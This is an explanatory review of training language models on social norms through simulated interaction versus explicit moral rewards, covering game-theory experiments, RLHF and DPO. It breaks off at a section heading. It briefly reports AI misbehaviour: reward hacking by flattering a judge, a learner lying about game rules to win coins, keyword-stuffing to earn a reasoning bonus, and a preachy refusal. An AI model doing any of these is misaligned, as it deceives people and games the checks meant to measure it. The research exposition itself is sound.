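# Simulated Social Interaction and Explicit Moral Reward as Training Signals for Social Norms

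## Social norms, sanctions and rewards

A social norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that a community shares and upholds by reacting to violations. Examples include keeping promises and standing at a certain distance from a stranger. Social scientists have no single definition, but the encyclopedia entry *Norms* identifies three elements that many definitions share: a norm prescribes or forbids some behaviour, people other than the actor enforce it with rewards and punishments, and group members recognise it and feel entitled to enforce it. A sanction, in the narrow sense, is a reaction that marks behaviour as a violation. It may be material, like a fine, or symbolic, like a frown.

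Norms can shape behaviour without being codified, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) points out. They don't have to be useful either, and the same encyclopedia's *Social Norms* notes that many are inefficient and even widely unpopular. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silly rules" for arbitrary norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, that a community enforces although their content doesn't directly affect anyone's welfare. A reaction to a broken dress code can look much like a reaction to a broken promise, which matters for machines that learn from a community's reactions.

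Developers can teach norms to an AI system in two ways. In simulated interaction, they place the system among artificial agents that stand in for people, and the agents' reactions guide its learning. Alternatively, they can write the norm down as a reward, a list of principles or a body of labelled judgments. The strictest version of this second approach is an explicit moral reward, where the designers write a rule that gives each action or outcome a numerical score based on a stated moral norm. Both approaches provide a training signal, which is the information the learning procedure uses to make a behaviour more or less likely.

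### How a signal changes a model

Training changes a model's policy, which is what the model does in each situation. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, describe a policy as a mapping from states to actions. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the text it produces next. The model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to compute the probability of each possible next word. Training changes the policy by changing these weights.

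Supervised fine-tuning does this with examples, each pairing a question with a good answer. It adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to each word of the good answer. People traditionally wrote these answers at considerable expense, but a stronger model can now write them instead, as Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, a survey of ways to train large language models (LLMs) with less human labour. An example shows the model one acceptable thing to do, but not how bad the alternatives would have been, or why.

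Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The learner observes a state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that lead to high total future reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, as in R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The learner has to try some actions whose value is still uncertain, or it would never find better ones. Developers who apply the method to a language model commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that training for reward does not ruin its ability to write coherent text.

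People can say which of two answers is better on many qualities for which nobody can write a scoring rule. Preference data records these comparisons as a question, two or more answers, and the answer preferred by a judge, who may be a person or another model. Tennant and colleagues give toxicity as an example, since developers have made language models less toxic using rankings alone, without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. However, a ranking doesn't include the judge's reason. A judge who prefers a polite answer to a rude one may be rewarding politeness, accuracy or length, and the record is the same in all three cases.

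A reward model is a second model, trained on those rankings to predict how a judge would score an answer, including answers the judge never saw. In the usual formulation, the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so a one-point lead means the judge prefers A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as the reward. When the judges are human, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

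### One norm by two routes

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard setting for the norm "do not betray someone who has just cooperated with you". Two players meet repeatedly, and each chooses to cooperate or defect. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a version in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 4, and the cooperator earns nothing. In any single round, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

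A designer can write the norm directly into the reward by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the learner defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round. The learner then doesn't need to encounter objections from others, and anyone reading the rule can see which conduct it punishes. But the rule considers only the partner's last move and the learner's current one. If a partner betrays the learner ten times in a row and then cooperates once, the rule still penalizes the learner for defecting next, which many people would think absurd.

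A simulated partner's retaliation can make defection unprofitable without an explicit penalty. Consider a learner that plays for points against a partner using Tit-for-Tat, which copies the learner's previous move. Cooperating throughout earns 3 points a round, while defecting throughout earns 4 points in the first round and 1 point in each round after that. With a discount factor of γ, the totals are 3/(1 − γ) for cooperation and 4 + γ/(1 − γ) for defection, so cooperation earns more whenever γ is greater than one third. Alternating between the two moves does no better than cooperating above that threshold.

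However, retaliation teaches the learner only not to betray partners who retaliate, which is narrower than the norm. The learner still scores more points by defecting against a partner who always cooperates, whereas a penalty written into the reward applies whoever the partner is.

Besides copying a move, simulated people can refuse to play again, complain, or give the learner a low rating. Developers can convert each of these reactions into one of the signals above. The points the learner loses when a partner refuses to play again serve as a reward signal, and the ratings serve as preference data. A complaint can prompt a revised answer, which then becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning.

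Many social reactions carry little information. Wynn and colleagues built a debate among language models in which the established members all follow a hidden rule, and a newcomer who breaks it receives only the words "No response." The newcomer can tell that something was wrong, but it has to work out what. Its weights stay fixed, so it learns from what it observes as the debates go on and is not being trained in the strict sense. When partners shun a learner after a betrayal, the learner has the same problem. The evidence fits "never defect after cooperation", "never defect", and possibly some rule about the wording of its last message.

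Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, in a research agenda for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the term normative competence for the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. With a written penalty, the learner does not have to work out the attribution. One way to fail at attribution is over-imitation, which means copying behaviour that the community shows but does not require.

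### Top-down and bottom-up

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers, drew a similar contrast well before language models. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) trace it to work by Gips in 1991 and by Allen and co-authors in 2000. *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 article by Allen, Smit and Wallach, was later organised around the contrast, and its subtitle lists top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

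*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) distinguishes top-down from bottom-up approaches. In a top-down approach, an ethical theory such as utilitarianism or the golden rule defines how the system evaluates a course of action. In a bottom-up approach, the designers create an environment where the agent explores, learns and is rewarded for praiseworthy behaviour, and any goal is "an ideal to be discovered".

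Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, note that top-down designers can use hard constraints, which the system must never violate, or soft ones, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. Rules can also conflict. In their paper on hybrid approaches, Tennant and colleagues cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot facing two conflicting laws stops moving and so endangers its human colleagues. They grant that explicit rules are easy to oversee, but rules miss preferences that people cannot put into words. Learning from experience can pick up such preferences and adapt as they change, but it needs a great deal of experience and does not guarantee that the agent learns what its designers intended.

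They treat the two approaches as ends of a continuum and propose working in the middle, combining principles that people state with behaviour that the agent learns. They place RLHF at the bottom-up end. In the middle they put moral rewards in games and Constitutional AI, a method in which language models judge answers against a written list of principles called the constitution.

The continuum is useful, but "bottom-up" has come to cover different things. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) uses it to mean learning from enough correctly labelled data. Similarly, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million annotations of moral judgments. Nobody reacts to Delphi's behaviour while it learns, whereas Wallach's agent acts in an environment and experiences the consequences. But if that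 agent receives rewards for praiseworthy behaviour, as Wallach describes, somebody has already decided what deserves praise, so a bottom-up environment can have a top-down norm built into its reward.

### Content, form and setting

It helps to split the contrast into separate questions, because the answers vary independently.

A designer, a pool of paid raters, or a group of simulated agents may decide the content of a norm, and the simulated agents' standards come from their own training and instructions. Tennant and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose values a system should follow, and treat the values as interchangeable. That is reasonable in a paper about method, but the question matters when comparing training signals, because a method that seems to let norms emerge may have given that decision to whoever wrote the simulated agents' prompts.

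The signal can be a number, a ranking, a piece of text or an example to copy. Its form can change before it reaches the model, as when a reward model converts rankings into numbers.

Cao and colleagues classify social interaction as feedback from the environment, separate from feedback from other models. The two categories overlap when the simulated people are themselves language models. The difference is then whether those models grade an answer from outside the simulation or take part in a scene and respond to it.

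The table compares the main methods on these questions. Stable Alignment, in the fourth row, trains a language model on discussions in a simulated society.

| Method | Who decides the content | Form of the signal | Inside a simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma | The designers | Number | Yes, a game with another player |
| Human preference data | The raters and those who instruct them | Ranking, then number | No |
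| Constitution | The authors of the principles; a model applies them | Text, examples and rankings | No |
| Stable Alignment | Simulated peers, within limits that their prompts and training set | Text, ratings and revised examples | Yes |
| Simulated consequences of an answer | The model that plays out the scene, with any criteria its designers add | Text, then revised examples | Yes |
| Simulated customers or voters | The audience, through its choices; nobody need state a norm | Choices between messages, sometimes with text | Yes |
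| Sanctions within a group of agents | The group, or experimenters who give it a hidden rule | Penalties, refusals and observed behaviour | Yes |

The first row combines simulation with explicit reward, so it does not fit a simple opposition between the two. A designer wrote the moral rule, but the rule scores behaviour in a simulated game against a partner who may retaliate. Human preference data does not fit the opposition either, because it involves no simulation and may not involve a stated norm.

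### Three tests

Each kind of signal has costs that the others avoid, and three tests bring them out.

Data requirements cover everything a method needs to change a model's behaviour: human labels, example answers, simulated encounters, computation, and the labour of writing rules or building a world. An explicit reward can work without human labels, but Tennant and colleagues concede in their study of the game that someone has to specify it for each environment, whereas preference data can describe any domain in ordinary language. Simulations shift the work to building a world, and a simulated society complex enough to teach morality might be very hard to define.

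Behaviour is robust if it persists when circumstances change. Situations may differ from those in training, simulated people may react differently from real ones, or an adversary may have planted misleading examples in the data. The learner can also cause problems through reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while defeating its purpose, for example by flattering the judge to get higher ratings. The more strongly training optimises for the reward, the more such exploits are worth finding.

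Interpretability is whether a person can tell which norm the training rewards, and correct it when it is wrong. The penalty for betrayal is easy to interpret because anyone can read it and change it. A million rankings are much harder to interpret. A simulated conversation falls somewhere in between, because its comments are in plain language but may not express one consistent standard. Even a readable signal does not show what the model learned, so the designers have to test separately whether the penalty taught it to honour cooperation or only to avoid one move in one game.

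## A moral norm written as a reward function

The penalty for betraying a cooperator comes from an experiment that Tennant and colleagues ran on Gemma2-2b-it, a Google language model with roughly two billion parameters. They chose a small model because many agents will have to run on individual devices with little compute. They object to human preference data because the values in it are implicit, so developers may not find out what a model has learned until people are using it. They tested whether a one-line rule could change a model's behavior instead.

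### The game as the model sees it

Each round begins with a short prompt containing the points (3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), both players' previous moves, and a request for the next move. The prompt never mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation or defection, and it labels the moves "action1" and "action2", because the game is so famous that the model might otherwise have repeated an answer from its original training data.

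The model is also asked in the prompt which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points". This wording stays the same even when the reward penalizes the higher-scoring move, so the model's moral conduct can't come from the instructions.

The main opponent plays Tit-for-Tat. Tennant and colleagues expected this strategy to be good for teaching reciprocity because it retaliates, forgives and is easy to understand. In other runs, the opponent is a second language model that is learning at the same time, so neither player faces a stable opponent. The researchers also trained the model against opponents that move at random, always cooperate or always defect.

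### Four rewards

The experiment compares four rewards. The game reward is the model's own points, as for a selfish player. The deontological reward is −ξ when the model defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. It is named after the branch of ethics that judges acts by whether they respect duties. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, because utilitarianism judges acts by the total welfare they produce. The last reward combines the model's own points with the deontological penalty. All four also deduct 6 points for any answer other than the two action names.

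Tennant and colleagues set the penalty ξ at 3. The table shows the model's reward when the opponent cooperated in the previous round and cooperates again in this one.

| Reward | Formula for a valid move | If the model defects | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Own points | 4 | 3 |
| Deontological | −ξ for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own points + opponent's points | 4 | 6 |
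| Game plus deontological | Own points, minus ξ for defecting after the opponent cooperated | 1 | 3 |

Only the game reward favours defection here. Under the combined reward, defecting earns 4 − ξ and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating earns more in this round whenever the penalty ξ exceeds 1. The threshold is the same if the opponent cooperated last time but defects now, because defecting then earns 1 − ξ and cooperating earns 0.

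Whether the combined reward discourages betrayal therefore depends on the size of the penalty relative to the extra points that betrayal earns. If a designer multiplied all the points by ten and left the penalty at 3, betrayal would earn 37 and cooperation 30, so the model would learn to betray under the combined reward. The purely deontological reward doesn't have this weakness, because the penalty is its only term.

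The rewards differ more when the opponent has just defected. The deontological reward is then 0 whatever the model does. The combined reward is one point higher for defecting than for cooperating. Since it is higher for cooperating after the opponent has cooperated, a model that maximised it round by round would play Tit-for-Tat. The utilitarian reward is two points higher for cooperating, whatever the opponent did before or does now.

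### What the models learned

With the deontological reward, the model quickly learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator, succeeding nearly 100 per cent of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although the reward did not depend on its move after an opponent defected. The utilitarian reward led to mutual cooperation with Tit-for-Tat. With the combined reward, the model cooperated and defected about equally often across five runs but still learned not to defect against a cooperator, roughly as expected from the arithmetic of the rewards.

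The game reward produced near-total defection, even though cooperating with Tit-for-Tat earns more unless the player discounts the future heavily. Tennant and colleagues describe defection as a classic equilibrium against this opponent. A more likely explanation is that their training credits each move only with the reward from its own round, so a defection isn't penalized for the retaliation it provokes in the next round.

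An experiment that assigned credit differently supports this reading. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) credited each move with the discounted points from the rest of the game. A self-interested learner trained this way against a fixed partner that reciprocates came to cooperate. A partner's reaction can teach a norm only if the training procedure connects the reaction to the act that caused it. A penalty written into the reward function avoids this problem because it arrives in the same round as the offence.

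When the opponent was another learning model, the game and deontological rewards gave results similar to those against Tit-for-Tat, while the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

Tennant and colleagues also tested whether a moral reward could undo a selfish strategy that a model had already learned. They trained a model on the game reward for half the usual period, until it was selfish, and then switched to a moral reward for the other half. The model only partly unlearned its selfish strategy, and it cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward from the start. In later tests, though, the two groups played similarly. By "unlearning" they mean a change in the model's priorities, not a loss of knowledge, so the model may still be able to play selfishly.

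### Transfer to four other games

A model that has learned a norm should also apply it in games with different payoffs. The researchers tested theirs on four other two-player games, using new action names and an opponent that moves at random. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a lone cooperator gets nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In Defective Coordination, they also want to make the same choice, and each earns 4 points if both defect but only 1 if both cooperate.

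Moral regret is the gap between the highest moral reward a game allows and the moral reward the model received. Deontological regret was very small for the model trained on the deontological reward, which almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games.

The utilitarian model did less well. It nearly always cooperated, regardless of what the opponent had done or what the payoffs were. The next table shows the two players' combined points under this policy if the opponent picks each action half the time.

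| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Average if the model always cooperates | Average if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Always cooperating achieves 90 per cent of the highest possible total in Chicken, 83 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 69 per cent in the Stag Hunt. It achieves half in Bach or Stravinsky, where no strategy does better against a random opponent. It achieves only an eighth in Defective Coordination, where defecting would have quadrupled the total. Measured regret follows the same pattern, with the best results in Chicken and the worst in Defective Coordination.

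The training game explains the failure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always raises the total by two points, so "maximise the total" and "always choose the cooperative action" earn exactly the same reward, however long the model trains on that game. The model learned the second, simpler rule. Tennant and colleagues give much the same explanation, and add that the model may also be unable to take its opponent's previous move into account.

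The deontological result needs similar caution. In Bach or Stravinsky, "defecting" just means going to the other concert, which betrays nobody. In Defective Coordination, the norm is harmful because it forbids a player whose partner has just cooperated from switching to the action that could earn both of them 4 points. Low regret in these games shows that the model obeys the rule, even where the rule serves no purpose. The utilitarian model also scored just as well on deontological regret, since a player who always cooperates never betrays a cooperator. The deontological model mostly defected after its opponent defected, which is better evidence that it had learned something conditional, since it was at least reacting to the opponent's conduct.

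The effect weakened as the prompts became less like the training format. When the researchers described the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the models chose much as before. In a story about two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no points, the models' choices were closer to random, although the morally trained models still leaned towards cooperation and the selfish one towards defection. Swapping the meanings of the two trained action names changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that part of what they had learned was attached to the names.

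### Exploitation

Tennant and colleagues didn't directly test whether others could exploit their models, but the reward formulas offer some evidence. Suppose the opponent defects in every round. Under the utilitarian reward, the model receives 4 for cooperating (0 for its own points plus 4 for the opponent's) and only 2 for defecting. Training therefore teaches it to keep cooperating, because the reward depends only on the total points. The combined reward favours retaliation, giving 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The deontological reward is 0 for either choice, so whether the model protects itself depends on the habits it happens to form in situations the rule doesn't cover. The deontological models leaned towards cooperation in training and towards retaliation in the later tests.

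Piche and colleagues tested models trained on the sum of both players' points. In their game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player holds a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each proposes a split. They earn the highest combined score by telling the truth and giving every coin to the player with the winning hand.

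Models trained on the summed reward did this almost perfectly, averaging 49.9 points a round when paired with each other. Against selfish models, which were trained only on their own points, they averaged 17.5 while their opponents averaged 50.6. The selfish models averaged only 27.5 each when paired with each other, but that was still more than the summed-reward models got against them.

To fix this, Piche and colleagues adapted a training method called Advantage Alignment. It adds a term to the training signal for the model's own points. The term is how much a move helps the partner, multiplied by how well the model has done in recent rounds. After good rounds, training strengthens moves that help the partner, and after bad rounds it strengthens moves that hurt the partner. The resulting models averaged 26.2 against defectors, who got 30.0. They resemble the agents that Lerer and Peysakhovich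 built for simpler environments in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). Lerer and Peysakhovich described those agents as nice, provokable and forgiving, meaning that they start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation, and then try to return to cooperation.

This protection has drawbacks. The reciprocating models averaged 41.6 with each other, well below the 49.9 that pure cooperators achieve. They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. Training was unreliable too. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs using the same settings on a model from another family broke down.

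A reward that combines the model's own points with a penalty for betraying cooperators looks like the best of the simple rewards on this evidence, because it discourages both exploiting others and being exploited. None of these studies tested a language model trained on that combination against an opponent trained to beat it.

### What each reward has to observe

Computing the utilitarian reward requires both players' points in every round, or a reliable estimate of them. These are easy to get in a game with a published payoff table, but in a real negotiation the other side's gains are usually private, and it may have good reason to misreport them. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues trained a selfish learner against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock so that it could ask for more coins, and the larger model accepted the claim.

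The deontological reward needs only the model's current move and the opponent's previous one, so it avoids having to measure welfare. Tennant and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because an agent often sees what others do but not what they gain. But someone must first decide which moves count as cooperation. The game defines this, while outside it people can disagree about whether a low opening offer is a betrayal or ordinary bargaining.

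Both requirements apply mainly during training. Developers can compute a utilitarian reward in a simulator where every payoff is visible, then deploy the model where the payoffs are hidden. Advantage Alignment already uses the partner's payoffs only in training. Other research tries to remove the need to see other agents' payoffs altogether. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), for example, is about cooperation among agents that don't observe one another's rewards.

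### Stating the norm without training on it

Telling a model about the norm would take much less compute than training it. Tennant and colleagues added moral instructions to the untrained Gemma model, but it failed to answer with a valid action name, so they could not assess its morals.

Larger models can at least play such games. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them in two games with a moral story attached, without training them on a moral reward. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally, so each player gains by letting others pay.

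In one story, the model runs a company that competes with another to build a language model. The company can train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one company does so, it wins 75 per cent of the new users. If both do, watchdogs notice and the market shrinks. The other stories involve reporting earnings honestly to a business partner and choosing a cleaner production process. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal.

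Every model behaved more morally with a story than without one. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o rose from 20.1 per cent in the neutral version to 68.1 per cent with a story, while its payoff fell from 79.8 to 32.3 per cent of the available range, largely because the moral option in these games gives a lower payoff.

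All the models also behaved less morally when a low payoff could end the game for them, and when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than the public goods game. Most behaved best in the story about honest reporting and worst in the one about privacy. This ranking is odd because dishonest reporting harms only the other player, while a privacy violation harms people outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models respond to the relationship between the players, who are partners in the reporting story and competitors in the privacy story.

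These models date from early 2025 or before. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer ones in simulated populations playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. So current models may start from a more cooperative baseline. But a model can be generally ready to cooperate without following a norm, because that readiness need not change with the stakes or the partner's conduct.

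### Examples computed from a utility function

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had baseline GPT-4o play a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. GPT-4o cooperated 97 per cent of the time when moving first and returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 31 per cent for people in an earlier laboratory study. People also adjusted to the size of the payoffs, but GPT-4o hardly did. Its cooperation stayed high even when the prompt told it to be self-interested or to balance self-interest against morality.

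Lu and colleagues therefore wrote the preferences down as utility functions, formulas that score a strategy by how good its results are for the agent. They computed the best strategy for many different payoffs and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the answers and the reasoning behind them. This is supervised fine-tuning, so the score is never used as a reward, but the formulas still determine the answers the model is trained to give.

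The formula for the self-interested agent is its expected points, given what it believes others will do. The moral agent follows a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow:

utility = (1 − κ) × expected points given its beliefs about others + κ × expected points if the other player used the same strategy

Lu and colleagues set κ, the weight on morality, at 0.5. Both agents believe that other players behave like the people in the laboratory study, who cooperated 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent after the other player cooperated, and 11 per cent after the other player defected.

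In one training example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A self-interested agent that moves first expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it should cooperate. When it moves second, it should always defect, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34.

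The moral formula gives a different answer for the same payoffs. Two strategies both open with cooperation and punish defection, but one returns cooperation and the other betrays a cooperative opener. If the agent is equally likely to move first or second, the strategy that returns cooperation has an expected value of 49.7 against the population the agent expects and 81 if everyone adopts it, for a utility of 65.3. The strategy that betrays has values of 51.2 and 62, for a utility of 56.6. The moral agent therefore returns cooperation, giving up 1.5 points against the population it expects because the strategy is worth 19 points more if everyone adopts it.

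The formula doesn't always recommend cooperation. One of the test games pays 45 each for mutual cooperation, while a betrayal pays 90 to the betrayer and 10 to the other player. If everyone betrayed those who opened with cooperation, each player would average 50 over the two roles, which is more than 45, so a strict application of the rule favours betrayal. The trained moral agent had apparently learned this, since it returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time in that game and 100 per cent of the time in the other five. The original GPT-4o returned it 90 per cent of the time in that game. Their averages over all six games are similar (98 per cent for the original and 89 per cent for the moral agent), and only the game with unusual payoffs shows that they follow different rules. It is unclear whether people would endorse the moral agent's choice. A written norm can have consequences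 its designers might not have noticed, although here they can trace them back to the formula.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent on only 400 examples. The self-interested agent opened with cooperation in every test game, even when its own stated beliefs made defection the better choice. The researchers suspect this happened because the training examples included many cases where opening with cooperation was right.

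Results were worse on the Ultimatum Game, which the training didn't include. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get very little if the other refuses. In the most unequal version, accepting is worth 15 points and refusing 10, so a self-interested player should accept, but the agent meant to be self-interested never did. The weight on morality estimated from each agent's choices was 0.41 for the moral agent, close to the intended 0.5, but 0.17 for the self-interested one, whose target was 0.

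Some differences between the self-interested agent and the moral agent carried over to unfamiliar settings. In questions about self-driving cars, both agents approved of cars that sacrifice passengers to save more lives. The self-interested agent became less willing to buy one when its family would be riding in it, while the moral agent's answer stayed the same. In a simulated market with two sellers, under prompts that encouraged competition, the self-interested agent set the price that theory predicts for competing firms, and the moral agent priced well below it. Under prompts that nudged the sellers towards collusion, all the models priced above the competitive level, with the original GPT-4o highest and the moral agent lowest.

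### Moral dilemmas in prose

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) applies an explicit reward to written moral dilemmas, scoring the model's reasoning as well as its choice. It starts from 680 scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. In one, the choice is whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who can't fight now but soon will.

For each scenario, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. It then picked the action that each framework supports. For the wounded soldier, it chose killing him under utilitarianism and refusing under the other two. Anyone can read the scoring rule, but the moral content comes from Claude's interpretation of the three frameworks, so the reward is less explicit than it appears.

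The rule gives 3 points for choosing the action that the target framework supports, −1 for the other action, and −3 if the answer is unclear. It then adds 0.3 points for each word in the reasoning that appears on a list of the framework's typical vocabulary, up to a maximum of 2. The cap keeps vocabulary from making up for a wrong choice, since a wrong answer can earn at most 1 point and a right answer earns at least 3. However, the bonus rewards the words themselves, so a model can earn it by using words like "duty" without basing its reasoning on duty.

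An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, for each framework. They used 119 scenarios on which the frameworks disagree and tested the models on 50 others, with a prompt that doesn't mention any framework. The results were uneven:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
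| Trained for utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained for deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The table has no row for virtue ethics because training on it only lowered the virtue score, so the best result was the starting value of 0.586. An and Du attribute this to the base model's existing preference for virtue ethics, which might explain a small gain but not a decline. The deontology score also fell, after peaking halfway through training, whereas the utilitarian score was highest at the end.

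An and Du start with the share of each framework's preferred actions that the model chooses. They convert the three shares, s, into scores that add up to 1 by dividing exp(s/τ) for each framework by the sum of the three exponentials, so the scores are not percentages of answers. A small τ magnifies differences between the shares. Since each share lies between 0 and 1, scores as far apart as 0.964 and 0.014 are possible only if τ is below about 0.24. The base model's apparently strong preference for virtue ethics, 0.586 against 0.207, therefore reflects a difference of at most 25 percentage points in its actual choices.

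The published figures are also each model's best score at any point in training, as measured on the 50 test scenarios. Choosing the peak score inflates the results, particularly for deontology, where the score at the end of training was lower. The utilitarian gain is too large for this selection to explain. It shows that an explicit reward can shift a model's choices on dilemmas that weren't in its training set, at least when they have the same two-option format and come from the same source.

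## Written principles and human preferences as rewards

A payoff formula only works for norms about things that have payoffs, and most norms are about other things. Suppose a user wants to get out of helping a friend move house on Saturday and asks an assistant to write a text message falsely saying that the user is ill. The assistant could write a convincing message about a fever (answer A), write a warm message that declines without inventing an illness and briefly tell the user why (answer B), or refuse and lecture the user about honesty (answer C). Honesty towards the friend counts against A, the user's wishes count against B and C, and most people would find C insufferable. People disagree about how much a white lie matters, and a payoff formula can't resolve that disagreement.

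Developers can still train a model on such a norm. They can collect people's choices between answers, train a classifier to recognise acceptable behaviour, or write principles in ordinary language and have a model apply them.

### From choices to a reward model

RLHF had an early success in summarising text. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported that models trained this way wrote better summaries than models ten times larger with only supervised training. In January 2022, OpenAI extended the approach to following instructions in general. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* describes the resulting InstructGPT models as more truthful and less toxic than their predecessor, GPT-3.

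The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, links a reward model's scores to raters' choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer B to answer A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores.

If 70 of 100 raters prefer the honest message B to the invented fever A, the reward model fits their choices best when the formula gives 0.7, meaning B's score is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 points above A's. If the two scores start out equal, the model predicts an even split, and training pushes them apart until the gap is close to 0.85. The scores can also predict choices between messages that no rater compared. If A scores 1 point above the lecture C, B scores 1.85 points above C, and the formula predicts that 86 per cent of raters would choose B over C.

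During reinforcement learning on these scores, the penalty for drifting from the original model is usually β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability the model now gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Anthropic researchers found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the average drift, so doubling the gain takes about four times as much drift. They also collected new human judgments and updated both the reward model and the model being trained every week. This helps because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those the raters saw.

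### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model with some algebra. For any set of scores, the policy with the best balance of reward and drift gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the score gives

r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

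probability that a rater prefers B to A = 1 / (1 + e^−β[ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) − ln(π(A)/π₀(A))])

Every term in the formula is now a probability that a language model already computes, so developers can adjust the model's weights until the formula fits the raters' choices, without training a reward model or generating new answers.

The formula also implies that a minority view can almost disappear from the model's answers. Suppose the original model was four times as likely to write A as B. To fit the 70–30 split with β at 0.5, training has to multiply the odds of B over A by (7/3)², or about 5.4, which makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, and the model almost never writes A. The 30 raters who saw no harm in the white lie then have almost no effect on what users get. Reinforcement learning with the same scores and the same β has the same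 optimum, so this isn't specific to DPO. Training often stops well short of the optimum, but it moves in that direction.

### Whose norm it is

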